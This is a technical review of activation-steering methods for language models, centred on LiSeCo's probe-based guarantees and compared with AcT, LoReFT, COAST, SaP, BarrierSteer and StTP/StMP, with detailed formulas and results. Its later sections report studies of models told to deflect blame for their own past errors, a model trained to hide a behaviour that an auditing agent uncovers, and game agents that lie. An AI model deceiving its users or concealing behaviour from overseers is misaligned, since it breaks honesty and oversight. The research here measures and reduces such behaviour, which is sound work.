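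Some of the later methods loosen the constraint. AURA's damping reduces the output of a neuron that responds strongly more than that of one that responds weakly. AcT's lines do the same wherever ω is below 1. DSAS with a fixed vector lowers the score by g(h) · c, which is close to zero for harmless activations, so it largely avoids steering too much. But g(h) can't exceed 1, so the reduction can't exceed c, however toxic the activation is. To guarantee that every score falls below a chosen limit, the operator has to calculate the size of each push from the activation's score.

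## How can an activation be guaranteed to land in an allowed region?

LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control) uses each activation's probe score to calculate how to change that activation. For a linear probe, a short formula gives the smallest change that brings the score within chosen limits. A few lines of algebra prove that this works for every possible activation, including one caused by an adversarial input. The proof would hold even if the probe's score were unrelated to toxicity, so the guarantee's practical value depends on how well the probe detects toxicity.

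### Defining the allowed region

Cheng and Amo Alonso train their probes before the model generates any text. For toxicity, they rated 30,000 Jigsaw comments with their scorer, trained one probe per layer on 24,000 of them, and held back the rest. Each probe took about two minutes to train, and on Llama 3 8B as few as 250 comments were enough for decent accuracy. They trained the sentiment probes on 30,000 scored reviews and tweets. The language probes needed no scorer because every training sentence was clearly in English or Spanish.

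The toxicity probes learn to match the scorer's number as well as its yes or no. This matters because the operator then sets limits on the same scale, a minimum α_min and a maximum α_max. The allowed region at layer l is the set of activations h for which

α_min ≤ σ(wₗ · h) ≤ α_max

To reduce toxicity, the operator sets α_min to 0 and α_max to some small number p. A high range would make the text more toxic. These formulas omit the probe's constant b, which can be included by replacing w · h with w · h + b throughout.

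### One problem for all layers, and a simpler one for each

Ideally, the operator would find the smallest set of changes that keeps the activation in the allowed region at every controlled layer. With θₗ for the change at layer l, the problem is to

minimise the sum of |θₗ|² over the controlled layers

subject to α_min ≤ σ(wₗ · (hₗ + θₗ)) ≤ α_max at each of them

and hₗ₊₁ = layerₗ₊₁(hₗ + θₗ), where h₀ is the embedded prompt.

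The size of the changes to the activations serves as a proxy for text quality, on the assumption that smaller changes keep the text closer to what the model would have written without steering.

The last condition makes the problem intractable. A change at layer 10 alters the activation that arrives at layer 11, and therefore how much steering layer 11 needs. Dynamic programming, the standard technique in control theory, starts at the last layer and works backwards, finding the best change at each layer for any activation that might arrive there. Transformer layers are too irregular for this to yield a formula, so the operator would have to search numerically, sending gradients back through the model for every token. Even then, the search could miss the best solution.

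Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore optimize each layer separately. When an activation arrives at a controlled layer, LiSeCo finds the smallest θ needed there, adds it, and passes the result on. The total intervention can be larger than necessary, because a slightly bigger push at layer 9 might have made several later ones unnecessary, and a layer-by-layer procedure can't account for that. But the limits still hold at every controlled layer, because LiSeCo enforces each one on the activation that arrives there. This compromise is worthwhile because optimality served only to protect the text, and an approximate minimum does that nearly as well.

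*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats the layers as linked and plans the steering across them. Its method, Activation-LQR, makes this planning manageable by approximating each layer as a linear function near the current activation. It steers the strength of a feature towards a target at each layer, with a bound on how far the strength can end up from that target. Using one target for all layers worked poorly because activations differ in size from layer to layer. LiSeCo largely avoids this problem because each layer's own probe converts p into a boundary for that layer.

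The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) classifies LiSeCo as state-feedback control, meaning that the controller measures the current state before acting on it, as a thermostat does. A fixed steering vector makes the same change whatever the current state.

### The smallest push

Take the limit σ(w · h) ≤ p at a single layer. The sigmoid always increases, so this limit is equivalent to

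w · h ≤ c, where c = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.1, c is about −2.20. The activations that meet the limit form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

If h is already in the half-space, the smallest change is no change. Otherwise, split θ into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The second part makes θ longer but contributes nothing to w · θ, so the smallest change doesn't have one, and θ must be some multiple kw. It should also go no further than the boundary, where w · (h + kw) = c. Because w · w = |w|², this gives k = (c − w · h)/|w|², and so

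θ = ((ln(p / (1 − p)) − w · h) / |w|²) w  if σ(w · h) > p

θ = 0  otherwise

The length of θ is (w · h − c)/|w|, the distance from h to the boundary. The altered activation h + θ is therefore the projection of h onto the half-space, the point in it nearest to h. When the operator also sets a lower limit, the allowed region is a slab between two parallel boundaries, and the formula uses the one that h has crossed. Hedström and colleagues use the same formula with a probe that predicts errors.

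Applying the formula takes one dot product and one vector addition per layer, a trivial addition to the model's computation. Cheng and Amo Alonso apply it from about layer 8 upwards, where the probes' accuracy levels off. The operator can set the limit p as close to 0 as they like, but not to 0, because the boundary would then be infinitely far away.

Implementations of LiSeCo should follow the algorithm in the main text, because the proof in the appendix uses the sigmoid of the limit p where it should use the inverse sigmoid. With p = 0.1, the appendix's formula would stop at w · h = 0.52 instead of −2.20, leaving the activation with a probe score of 0.63, well above the limit.

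### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries, the probe's weights are w = (3, 4), and the limit is p = 0.1. Then |w| = 5 and c = −2.20.

The activation (1, 0.5) gives w · h = 3 + 2 = 5, a score of 0.993. This value of w · h exceeds the limit of −2.20 by 7.20, so k = −7.20/25 = −0.288 and θ = (−0.86, −1.15). Adding θ gives the activation (0.14, −0.65), with w · h = −2.20 and a score of 0.1. The activation (0, 0) starts at a score of 0.5 and gets a shorter push in the same direction, θ = (−0.26, −0.35). The activation (−1, −0.5) starts at a score of 0.007, which is already allowed, so LiSeCo leaves it unchanged.

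A fixed steering vector of length 1 in the same direction is (−0.6, −0.8), and it lowers w · h by 5 every time.

| Activation | Score before | Length of LiSeCo's push | Score after LiSeCo | Score after a fixed push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.993 | 1.44 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.007 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

The fixed push leaves the first activation five times above the limit, moves the second more than twice as far as necessary, and moves the third when no change is needed.

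A gate like the one Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use in DSAS solves part of this. If the gate multiplies the fixed push by the probe's score, the three activations move by 0.993, 0.5 and 0.007. The third hardly moves, and the second ends with a score of 0.08, just inside the limit, but the first still ends at about 0.51, which is over the limit.

Lowering p means longer pushes and fewer abstentions. In their main comparison with other methods, Cheng and Amo Alonso set p to 0.005, which moves the boundary to c = −5.29. The first activation then needs a push of 2.06. The third, with its score of 0.007, now falls just outside the allowed region and needs a push of 0.06.

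### Checking the altered activations

Cheng and Amo Alonso ran two kinds of check on the activations. The first was the probes' accuracy on held-out examples, which in the middle layers ranged from about 80% for sentiment to nearly 100% for language. This is evidence that a flat boundary separates the two classes fairly well. It is weaker evidence that the probes' scores are right, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, while LiSeCo relies on the difference between 0.1 and 0.005.

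In the second check, they requested a series of narrow ranges, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01, and scored the altered activations with the trained probes. They tested toxicity, sentiment and language on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral-7B, and the scores fell inside the requested range in all nine combinations.

Apart from rounding errors and bugs, no other result was possible. Substituting the formula for θ into the probe gives

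w · (h + θ) = w · h + (c − w · h) = c

so the altered activation scores exactly p. The probe that grades the result is the one that determined the push. A probe with random weights would pass this check as easily as a good one. The check is still worth running, because it confirms that the code implements the formula and that the model's limited numerical precision doesn't spoil it. A more informative version would score the altered activations with a second probe, trained on different examples. If the second probe still rated them as toxic, the push would have exploited quirks of the first probe instead of removing whatever the model uses to represent toxicity.

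The formula also moves every activation it changes exactly onto the boundary. At p = 0.5, the probe is least certain there, which is one reason to choose a much smaller p.

### The reverse problem, and what a fixed vector is optimal for

LiSeCo fixes the score and minimises the change. In an appendix, Cheng and Amo Alonso fix the size of the change and minimise the score:

minimise σ(w · (h + θ)) subject to |θ|² ≤ β

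They call this the naturalness-first formulation, since it puts a hard limit on how far the activation can move and accepts whatever toxicity remains. The sigmoid is increasing, so the task is to make w · θ as negative as possible within the permitted length. The solution points directly against w and uses the whole length:

θ = −√β w / |w|

The appendix omits the minus sign because its proof maximises w · θ instead of minimising it. With β = 1, the correct formula lowers the score of the activation (1, 0.5) from 0.993 to 0.5, while the printed one raises it to 0.99995.

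The solution doesn't depend on the activation h, so every activation gets the same push. For β = 1, this push is the vector (−0.6, −0.8) from the worked example. A fixed steering vector along the probe's weights therefore lowers the score as far as possible for a given amount of movement. Inference-time intervention has this form, since it pushes straight across a probe's boundary by a set amount. It performs badly in the worked example only because the aim there is to meet a limit.

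### AcT and LoReFT in the same algebra

AcT and LiSeCo look very different, but both changes have the form

θ = Mh + β

where M is a matrix and β is now a vector. AcT replaces each entry a of the activation with ωa + β, so its M has the numbers ω − 1 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When the score is above the limit, LiSeCo's formula rearranges to

M = −wwᵀ / |w|²,  β = (c / |w|²) w

where wwᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of w. In the worked example, M has the rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (−0.48, −0.64), and β is (−0.26, −0.35). When the score is within the limit, M and β are both zero.

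LiSeCo uses the whole activation to decide how far to move it, but moves it only along w. AcT can adjust every entry independently, but doesn't guarantee that the activation will land in the allowed region. LiSeCo needs no matched pairs of toxic and harmless sentences, which Cheng and Amo Alonso count as another advantage, but AcT doesn't really need them either, since it pairs values by rank.

LoReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns to edit the activations of the prompt before the model starts to write. Its change is

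θ = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

LoReFT adds a change θ to the activation h. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that θ is the smallest change for which R(h + θ) = Wh + b, where the rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors and training determines R, W and b. LoReFT therefore sets the activation's position along those few directions to a target that depends on h, and doesn't change the activation in any direction perpendicular to them.

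LiSeCo's push is a special case of LoReFT's formula. If R has the single row w/|w|, W is zero and b is c/|w|, the formula becomes ((c − w · h)/|w|²) w, which is LiSeCo's push. LoReFT also places activations where its formula specifies, so in that narrow sense it has a guarantee. But its target is learned in training and has no scale on which an operator could request a toxicity below 0.1. LoReFT also has no condition for leaving an activation unchanged.

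### Is the shortest push the least harmful?

LiSeCo measures the size of a change by ordinary distance, which treats a step in any direction as equally harmful. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that this is wrong, because a language model uses some directions far more heavily than others. They run general text through the model, compute the average of hhᵀ over its activations, and call the resulting matrix Σ. They then measure the damage done by a change θ as

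θᵀΣθ

which is large when θ points in a direction along which ordinary activations are large. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed, fixes its angle to the steering vector, and searches among the activations that satisfy both conditions for the one with the least damage.

On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering increases both this measure and plain distance, so the correlations alone don't show that Σ is better than plain distance. More convincingly, COAST steered more successfully than Slerp while preserving the model's performance. Slerp rotates an activation towards the steering vector, and COAST reduces to it when all directions count equally.

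The same measure would fit into LiSeCo without weakening the guarantee. Minimising θᵀΣθ under the limit w · (h + θ) ≤ c gives

θ = ((c − w · h) / (wᵀΣ⁻¹w)) Σ⁻¹w

Suppose that squared changes to the second entry in the worked example are weighted four times as heavily as squared changes to the first. The best push for (1, 0.5) is then (−1.66, −0.55) instead of (−0.86, −1.15). The new push is longer (1.75 instead of 1.44), but its weighted sum of squared changes is a third smaller, and it still moves the activation exactly onto the boundary.

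### Regions with several sides or curved boundaries

A single flat boundary suits a single property, but *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) aims to exclude several kinds of harmful text at once. Its method, SaP (Safety Polytope), learns several boundaries from examples labelled only as safe or unsafe, and counts an activation as safe if it is on the safe side of all of them. Different boundaries turned out to respond to different kinds of harm.

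With several boundaries, LiSeCo's formula no longer suffices, because the shortest push across one boundary can carry the activation over another. SaP looks for the nearest safe activation, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes to the entries. Its formulation requires the result to be inside the allowed region, as LiSeCo's does. But the version Chen and colleagues tested solves the problem only approximately, with a few gradient steps that penalise violations, so the activation can still be outside the region when the procedure stops.

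Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, criticise SaP for its slow search and flat boundaries. The second criticism is only partly fair, since SaP applies its flat limits to features that a small nonlinear layer extracts from the activation. BarrierSteer trains a neural network b(h) to be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones, so the boundary can curve freely. When an activation is on the unsafe side, BarrierSteer moves it along the gradient of b, which takes the place of −w in LiSeCo's formula. The size of the push also depends on how the activation has moved since the previous token. BarrierSteer computes the push with a formula instead of a search, which makes steering 58 to 79 times as fast as with SaP. To enforce several boundaries at once, it merges their functions into one smooth function that is positive only where all of them are positive.

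The guarantee is weaker when the boundary is curved. The gradient describes b accurately only near the current activation, so a straight push can stop short of a boundary that bends away. The guarantee from Tran and colleagues assumes that this linear description is good over the distance of one step and that the network has learned the intended property. LiSeCo needs only the second assumption, and only for conclusions about toxicity itself.

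### StTP and StMP: steering past the boundary

LiSeCo moves an activation only as far as the boundary of the allowed region. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that move it well past the boundary, with dishonesty as their main target. They wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with an instruction to deflect.

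They averaged the activations over each response, trained a linear probe to tell honest responses from dishonest ones, and scaled the probe's weights to length 1 to get a direction v. The position of an activation h along this direction is ρ = v · h. The boundary is at ρ = m, with honest responses above it.

Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sends every activation below the boundary to the same position s:

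h′ = h + (s − ρ)v  if ρ < m

The target s is the average position of the honest training responses plus α of their standard deviations. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) makes the push proportional to the distance from the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v  if ρ < m

With α = 1, StMP moves an activation to its mirror image on the honest side of the boundary. With α = ½, it moves the activation onto the boundary, as LiSeCo does at p = 0.5. StTP and StMP both leave activations above the boundary unchanged, and both guarantee where the others land. StTP moves an activation from position ρ to s, while StMP moves it to m + (2α − 1)(m − ρ), which is above the boundary m whenever α exceeds ½. Unlike LiSeCo, both methods act at a single layer, so the guarantee applies only there.

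The settings that worked best on Llama 3.3 70B moved activations much further than was needed to cross the probe's boundary. StMP used α = 4, which takes an activation seven times as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it. StTP used α = 36, measured in standard deviations of averages over whole responses. These averages vary much less than single tokens do, so 36 standard deviations is less extreme than it sounds. Still, both values were the largest that Herbster and colleagues tried, and moving activations just across the boundary was evidently not enough to make the model honest.

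The methods were tested on 112 new scenarios with the dishonest system prompt in place, and another language model rated each answer's honesty from 0 to 100. With the honest prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 and Qwen3.6-27B scored 94. The evaluation also included two benchmarks, MMLU and MASK. MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

| Method | Llama, honesty | Llama, MMLU | Llama, MASK | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, MASK |
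|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 53.6% | 31 | 63.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69% | 77.1% | 80 | 78.8% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% | 81.2% | 66 | 78.4% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% | 75.5% | 54 | 76.0% |

All three methods made the models much more honest. The fixed vector did about as well as StTP on Llama and clearly better on Qwen. The advantage of steering by position should be that it leaves text alone when no correction is needed, and Llama did lose only about three points on MMLU with StMP. With StTP it lost sixteen, more than with the fixed vector. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to the position of the boundary. Llama's activations on ordinary exam questions fall around or below it, so StTP treats many of them as dishonest and moves them all the way to s, while StMP barely moves an activation that is just below the boundary. Qwen doesn't have this problem, and it lost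 less than a point with StTP.

A probe trained only on honest and dishonest answers can classify neutral text as either one. DSAS is less prone to this problem because its gate learns to distinguish toxic sentences from ordinary control sentences.

StTP's honesty score on Llama fell from 77 to 42 when Herbster and colleagues steered only the response's tokens instead of both the prompt's and the response's. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

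The honesty direction also reduced dishonesty that did not come from a system prompt. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Llama's MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. StTP raised it to 79.4% and StMP to 74.6%, using a direction taken from the model before fine-tuning. In AuditBench, an agent tries to uncover a behaviour that another model was trained to hide. The agent succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases with these methods, compared with 42 to 44% without steering.

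Results from the game Among Us call for more caution. Two AI players are secret impostors who have to lie to win, and steering them towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. The StMP result is more trustworthy, because some of the impostors' losses under StTP may come from playing badly. StTP had lowered this same model's MMLU score by sixteen points with the same honesty direction. Herbster and colleagues nevertheless held that StTP and StMP cause no measurable loss of ability, and they left out the fixed vector so that any change would reflect honesty and not weaker play.

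Herbster and colleagues also tested the methods on toxicity, using a system prompt that ordered the model to insult people. On a scale where 100 is entirely non-toxic, Llama scored 20 without steering, 85 with a fixed vector, 83 with StTP and 79 with StMP. The fixed vector had much worse side effects. A judge compared each steered model's answers to ordinary requests with the unsteered model's, where a 50% win rate means no loss. The fixed vector won 6% of the time at the strength used for detoxification, while StTP won 44 to 51% and StMP 49 to 53% across all strengths tested. Toxicity was measured at layer 26 and ordinary requests at layer 29, so the two sets of figures don't describe exactly the same intervention. The toxicity test also had only 42 prompts, all with an explicit order to be abusive, which is a different problem from the unprompted toxicity that RealToxicityPrompts measures.

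## Does a guaranteed activation give non-toxic text?

A guaranteed activation does not guarantee non-toxic text. LiSeCo guarantees that the probe will give every altered activation a low score. In experiments this makes the text less toxic on average, but some toxic text remains. Cheng and Amo Alonso state a condition under which the guarantee would extend to the text, but real probes don't meet it for several reasons.

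### The condition for a guarantee about text

Let p(h) be the score that the probe at some layer gives to an activation h, R(h) the text that the rest of the model produces from h, and a(·) the score that the scorer gives to a text. Lemma C.1 in the LiSeCo paper requires that

p(h) = a(R(h)) for every vector h

The proof requires the probe's score to always equal the text's score. If LiSeCo lowers the probe's score to 0.1, the text's score is then also 0.1.

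This is a very strong requirement. A linear probe gives the same score to all activations on the same flat surface parallel to its boundary. An activation at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B passes through 24 more nonlinear layers, and another neural network then scores the text. The remaining layers and the scorer would together have to reduce to a single weighted sum. If they did, most of LiSeCo would be redundant, because one push at one layer would determine the text's score.

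A weaker condition would be enough for a guarantee, namely that the probe never underestimates the text's score, so that a(R(h)) ≤ p(h) for every activation h that steering can produce. Keeping the probe's score at or below 0.1 would then keep the text's score at or below 0.1 too. But somebody would still have to prove the inequality for a network with billions of weights, and testing on examples cannot prove it.

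### Why an accurate probe isn't enough

The toxicity probes are about 90% accurate, so they put about one held-out comment in ten on the wrong side of 0.5. They are also trained to predict the score of text the model has just read, while the lemma is about text the model will go on to write. The two scores often agree, because models tend to continue in the same tone, but a harmless opening can lead to an insult.

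Steering also produces activations unlike those in the probe's training data, which come from human-written comments. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering with a fixed vector. The theorem rules out only exact matches, so a steered activation could still lie very close to a natural one. Even so, the probe's accuracy on human-written comments is only indirect evidence of its accuracy on steered activations.

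Later layers may not use the direction that the probe reads. LiSeCo enforces its limit again at each controlled layer, which stops the model from moving the activation back across the boundary, but the model can still use other directions that carry information about toxicity.

Toxicity is also a property of a whole text, while LiSeCo constrains the activation of one token at a time. The model picks its tokens at random, so a small risk at each token adds up over the text. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of making the text toxic, about 9.5% of 100-token texts would be toxic.

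Even a probe that satisfied the lemma would only guarantee the scorer's verdict. Abuse that the scorer overlooks would still get through.

### LiSeCo's effect on toxicity

Cheng and Amo Alonso measured how steering affected the text written by Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral-7B, using 186, 160 and 180 ten-word Jigsaw prompts respectively. All the prompts were harmless, but half had led the unsteered model to write toxic text. The results on preventing toxic text therefore rest on only 80 to 93 prompts per model. The steered models wrote up to 100 tokens for each prompt. The scorer that had supplied the probes' training labels also rated this text, and they measured its perplexity with a separate model, Qwen 2.5 3B.

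Choosing prompts because their unsteered continuations were toxic probably makes any method look somewhat better than it is. Some of those continuations were toxic by chance, and a second attempt without steering would also have been less toxic. The bias is probably modest here, because the model sampled only from its most likely tokens, which limits how much its continuations vary.

They compared LiSeCo with three alternatives:

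- **Prompting:** the instruction-tuned version of each model, with an instruction to be respectful and avoid harmful content
- **Activation Addition:** a vector from "toxicity" to "kindness"
- **AcT:** the transport maps of Rodríguez and colleagues

On the prompts that had led to toxic text, LiSeCo with a limit of 0.005 reduced toxicity about as well as the better alternatives and kept perplexity close to the unsteered model's, so its advantage there was mainly fluency. It did better on the other properties, roughly matching AcT at making text less negative and beating every alternative at switching from English to Spanish. Activation Addition was a weak baseline because it produced strings of repeated tokens at every strength from 1 upwards, and the best setting found for it had a strength of 1.

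On the prompts that had led to harmless text, LiSeCo preserved the low toxicity and the fluency. Prompting and Activation Addition noticeably reduced fluency, and AcT reduced it to a lesser extent.

The intervention can change the text very little. For example, given the opening "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories", unsteered Mistral continued with "of climbing stupidity submitted by our readers". With a limit of 0.1, it wrote the same words. With a limit of 0.01, it wrote "of climbing weirdness and hubris". With AcT, it switched to a different subject, an American woman whom the Japanese captured in 1942.

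Cheng and Amo Alonso tested how the limit affects the text by requesting a series of narrow score ranges, from around 0.01 to around 0.99, and counting the toxic continuations at each. In all three models, the share of toxic continuations fell steadily as the requested score fell, and the same pattern held for sentiment and language. An operator can therefore adjust the limit to make toxic text more or less frequent, but the requested score doesn't match the share of continuations that are toxic. Even the lowest range left some toxic continuations, whereas adjusting the limit for language shifted the text all the way from English to Spanish.

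Probe accuracy doesn't explain which properties LiSeCo controls well. The toxicity probes were more accurate than the sentiment probes, yet LiSeCo moved sentiment over a wider range than toxicity. The type of label doesn't explain it either. Toxicity and language scores were both close to all-or-nothing, yet toxicity was the hardest property to control and language was the easiest. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a property can be linearly readable without being fully controllable by linear methods.

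LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted property. When it steered English prompts towards Spanish, the model sometimes wrote several more English words before switching. The LiSeCo paper recommends the method for preventing a property rather than removing it. Every prompt in the toxicity test was harmless, so the toxicity results cover only the easier case. AURA, too, was less effective on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones. A likely reason is that attention keeps bringing in information from the prompt's tokens. This would fit Herbster and colleagues' finding that their method worked much better when it steered the prompt as well as the response.

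### Unfamiliar text

Users may supply a different kind of text from the one a probe was trained on. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested this only for switching from English to Spanish, so we don't know how well the toxicity results carry over to new kinds of text. They trained the probes on news, travel and textbook sentences, then tested them on 100 prompts each from poems, European Parliament proceedings and computer code. The table gives the average probability, according to a language classifier, that the continuation was Spanish.

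| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Performance hardly dropped for Llama and Mistral, which often wrote code comments in Spanish, but it collapsed for Gemma. The classifier may account for part of the drop on code, because it has to assign a human language to text full of English keywords, but that can't explain the result on parliamentary speeches.

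A common failure in Gemma was to write in French or Portuguese. The probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so it can easily classify other Romance languages as Spanish. The activation-level guarantee holds on any text, including the code prompts, but on unfamiliar text the probe's score no longer reliably indicates the language of the output. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that their guarantees hold for data like the training data, which understates what they prove and slightly misplaces the problem.

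### How many layers to steer

They also varied which layers LiSeCo controls, again for English to Spanish. Each cell gives the probability of Spanish, followed by output perplexity.

| Layers steered | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
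| All below layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 and above | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

Steering from layer 8 upwards gave the best balance between reducing toxicity and keeping the text fluent. Steering the early layers too brought no benefit in Llama or Mistral and made their text much less fluent, possibly because those layers are still processing the meaning of the input.

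The single-layer rows are evidence against the lemma's condition. LiSeCo moved the activation at each steered layer so that it met that layer's probe constraint. If any of these probes had predicted the language of the finished text, steering at its layer alone would have been enough. The comparison gives no figure for unsteered text, but if the prompts were half English and half Spanish, as in the main language test, a value near 0.45 means that steering a single layer of Gemma had little or no effect.

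### A larger test with more languages

Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, tested LiSeCo on eight models and all twelve source-and-target pairs of English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. A model reads the beginning of a short story in one language, and steering alone has to make it write the last sentence in another. The sentence passes only if it meets three requirements:

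- A classifier identifies it as the target language.
- Its meaning is closer to a plausible reference ending than to an implausible one.
- Its wording is not much more surprising than that of unsteered text in the target language.

For the third requirement, they used a simple model based on counts of short word sequences, because neural language models tend to score repetitive text too highly.

LiSeCo did better than a difference-of-means vector on five of the eight models: BLOOM, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Tiny Aya. The two methods were about equal on Qwen 3, and the difference-of-means vector did better on EuroLLM and Gemma 3. LiSeCo also needed less tuning, because it used the same setting on all five models where it did better, while the difference-of-means vector had its layer chosen separately for each model. This is a good practical result, although Amo Alonso, one of the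 researchers behind it, also co-invented LiSeCo.

For most models, the best limit on the probe's estimated probability of the wrong language was 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. If the probe's estimate were the probability for the finished text, a limit of 0.01 would have been low enough. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 10⁻⁸ moves the boundary in the probe's raw score, w · h, from −2.2 to −18.4. Herbster and colleagues also had to push activations far beyond the boundary to make a model honest.

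LiSeCo could steer every model into English, but on EuroLLM the only other switch that worked was from English to Spanish. Gemma 3 showed a milder form of this pattern. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a probe for two languages divides the whole activation space between them, so the region for Hindi, for example, also contains activations that belong to other languages. English may be easier to separate from other languages because it dominates the training data.

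They also suggest that an accurate probe can find a region that doesn't cause the model to write in the corresponding language. LiSeCo is useful for testing this because it guarantees that the activation is in the region, so text in the wrong language shows that being there isn't enough.

### The best direction for reading and the best direction for steering

LiSeCo pushes activations along the probe's weights w, a direction that is good for detecting the property but may not be good for changing it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the text's toxicity plus its informality, and the second entry is the informality alone. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the informality, so w = (1, −1). If toxic and harmless texts are equally informal on average, their mean activations differ only in the first entry, so the difference of means points along (1, 0).

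To lower the probe's score by 2, LiSeCo adds (−1, 1) to the activation. The score falls by exactly 2, as guaranteed, but half of that drop comes from raising the second entry. If the later layers determine toxicity from the first entry alone, the value they use has dropped by 1 instead of 2.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a series of directions

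w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, I is the identity matrix and Σ records how activations vary within each class. For small λ, the formula corrects strongly for this variation, as the probe in the example does. For large λ, it approaches the plain difference of means. They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector. To make the comparison fair, they set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

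For both truthfulness and sentiment, and in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means for sentiment, but only 21 to 64% as strongly for truthfulness, even though it was by far the better detector of truthfulness. They didn't test toxicity, and they calculated their probes with a formula instead of training them as Cheng and Amo Alonso did, so LiSeCo could lose more or less steering strength by using a probe.

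The activation-level guarantee doesn't depend on pushing along w. For any direction d that isn't at right angles to w, the push

θ = ((c − w · h) / (w · d)) d

also puts the activation exactly on the boundary w · h = c. In the example, d = (1, 0) gives the push (−2, 0), which removes the full amount of toxicity. The price is a longer push, of length 2 instead of 1.41.

However, the difference of means isn't always the best direction for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 upwards, a linear probe and the difference of means each separated invented names from real ones without error, yet adding the difference of means made the model invent more answers. A direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" also detected invented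 names almost perfectly, and adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

These two directions were about 83 degrees apart, so pushes along them would have almost nothing in common, and they would affect the text in opposite ways. Yet a guarantee based on either direction would be equally valid mathematically. High accuracy therefore doesn't determine which direction to steer along.

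For output format, by contrast, a single direction both detected the code-block markers that Gemma normally puts around data and, when added, removed them every time. The direction was the model's stored output vector for an opening brace minus the one for the marker. The samples in these experiments were small, mostly 20 to 55 questions per condition, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly found, across 24 binary concepts, that steering was stronger for concepts that the model's output step could already read from the activation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap for medical errors, which a probe can detect but a fixed vector doesn't correct.

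### Does the model use the feature?

A direction that steers well may not be one the model normally relies on. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature, only at the name's last token, to a high value that it also reaches on ordinary text. This added 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Setting it at the same token to the extreme value that steering had produced added 12 points. The original steering also acted on later tokens, which probably explains its larger effect.

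Steering can have a sizeable effect at natural values. Moving the activation along a refusal direction to its normal level for refused requests raised refusals by 29 points. A feature that works only at extreme values may act through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. That may not matter to an operator who just wants less toxic text, but it matters for a guarantee based on a probe. The meaning of the probe's scores comes from the natural activations it was trained on, and a limit such as 10⁻⁸ takes the activation far outside that range.

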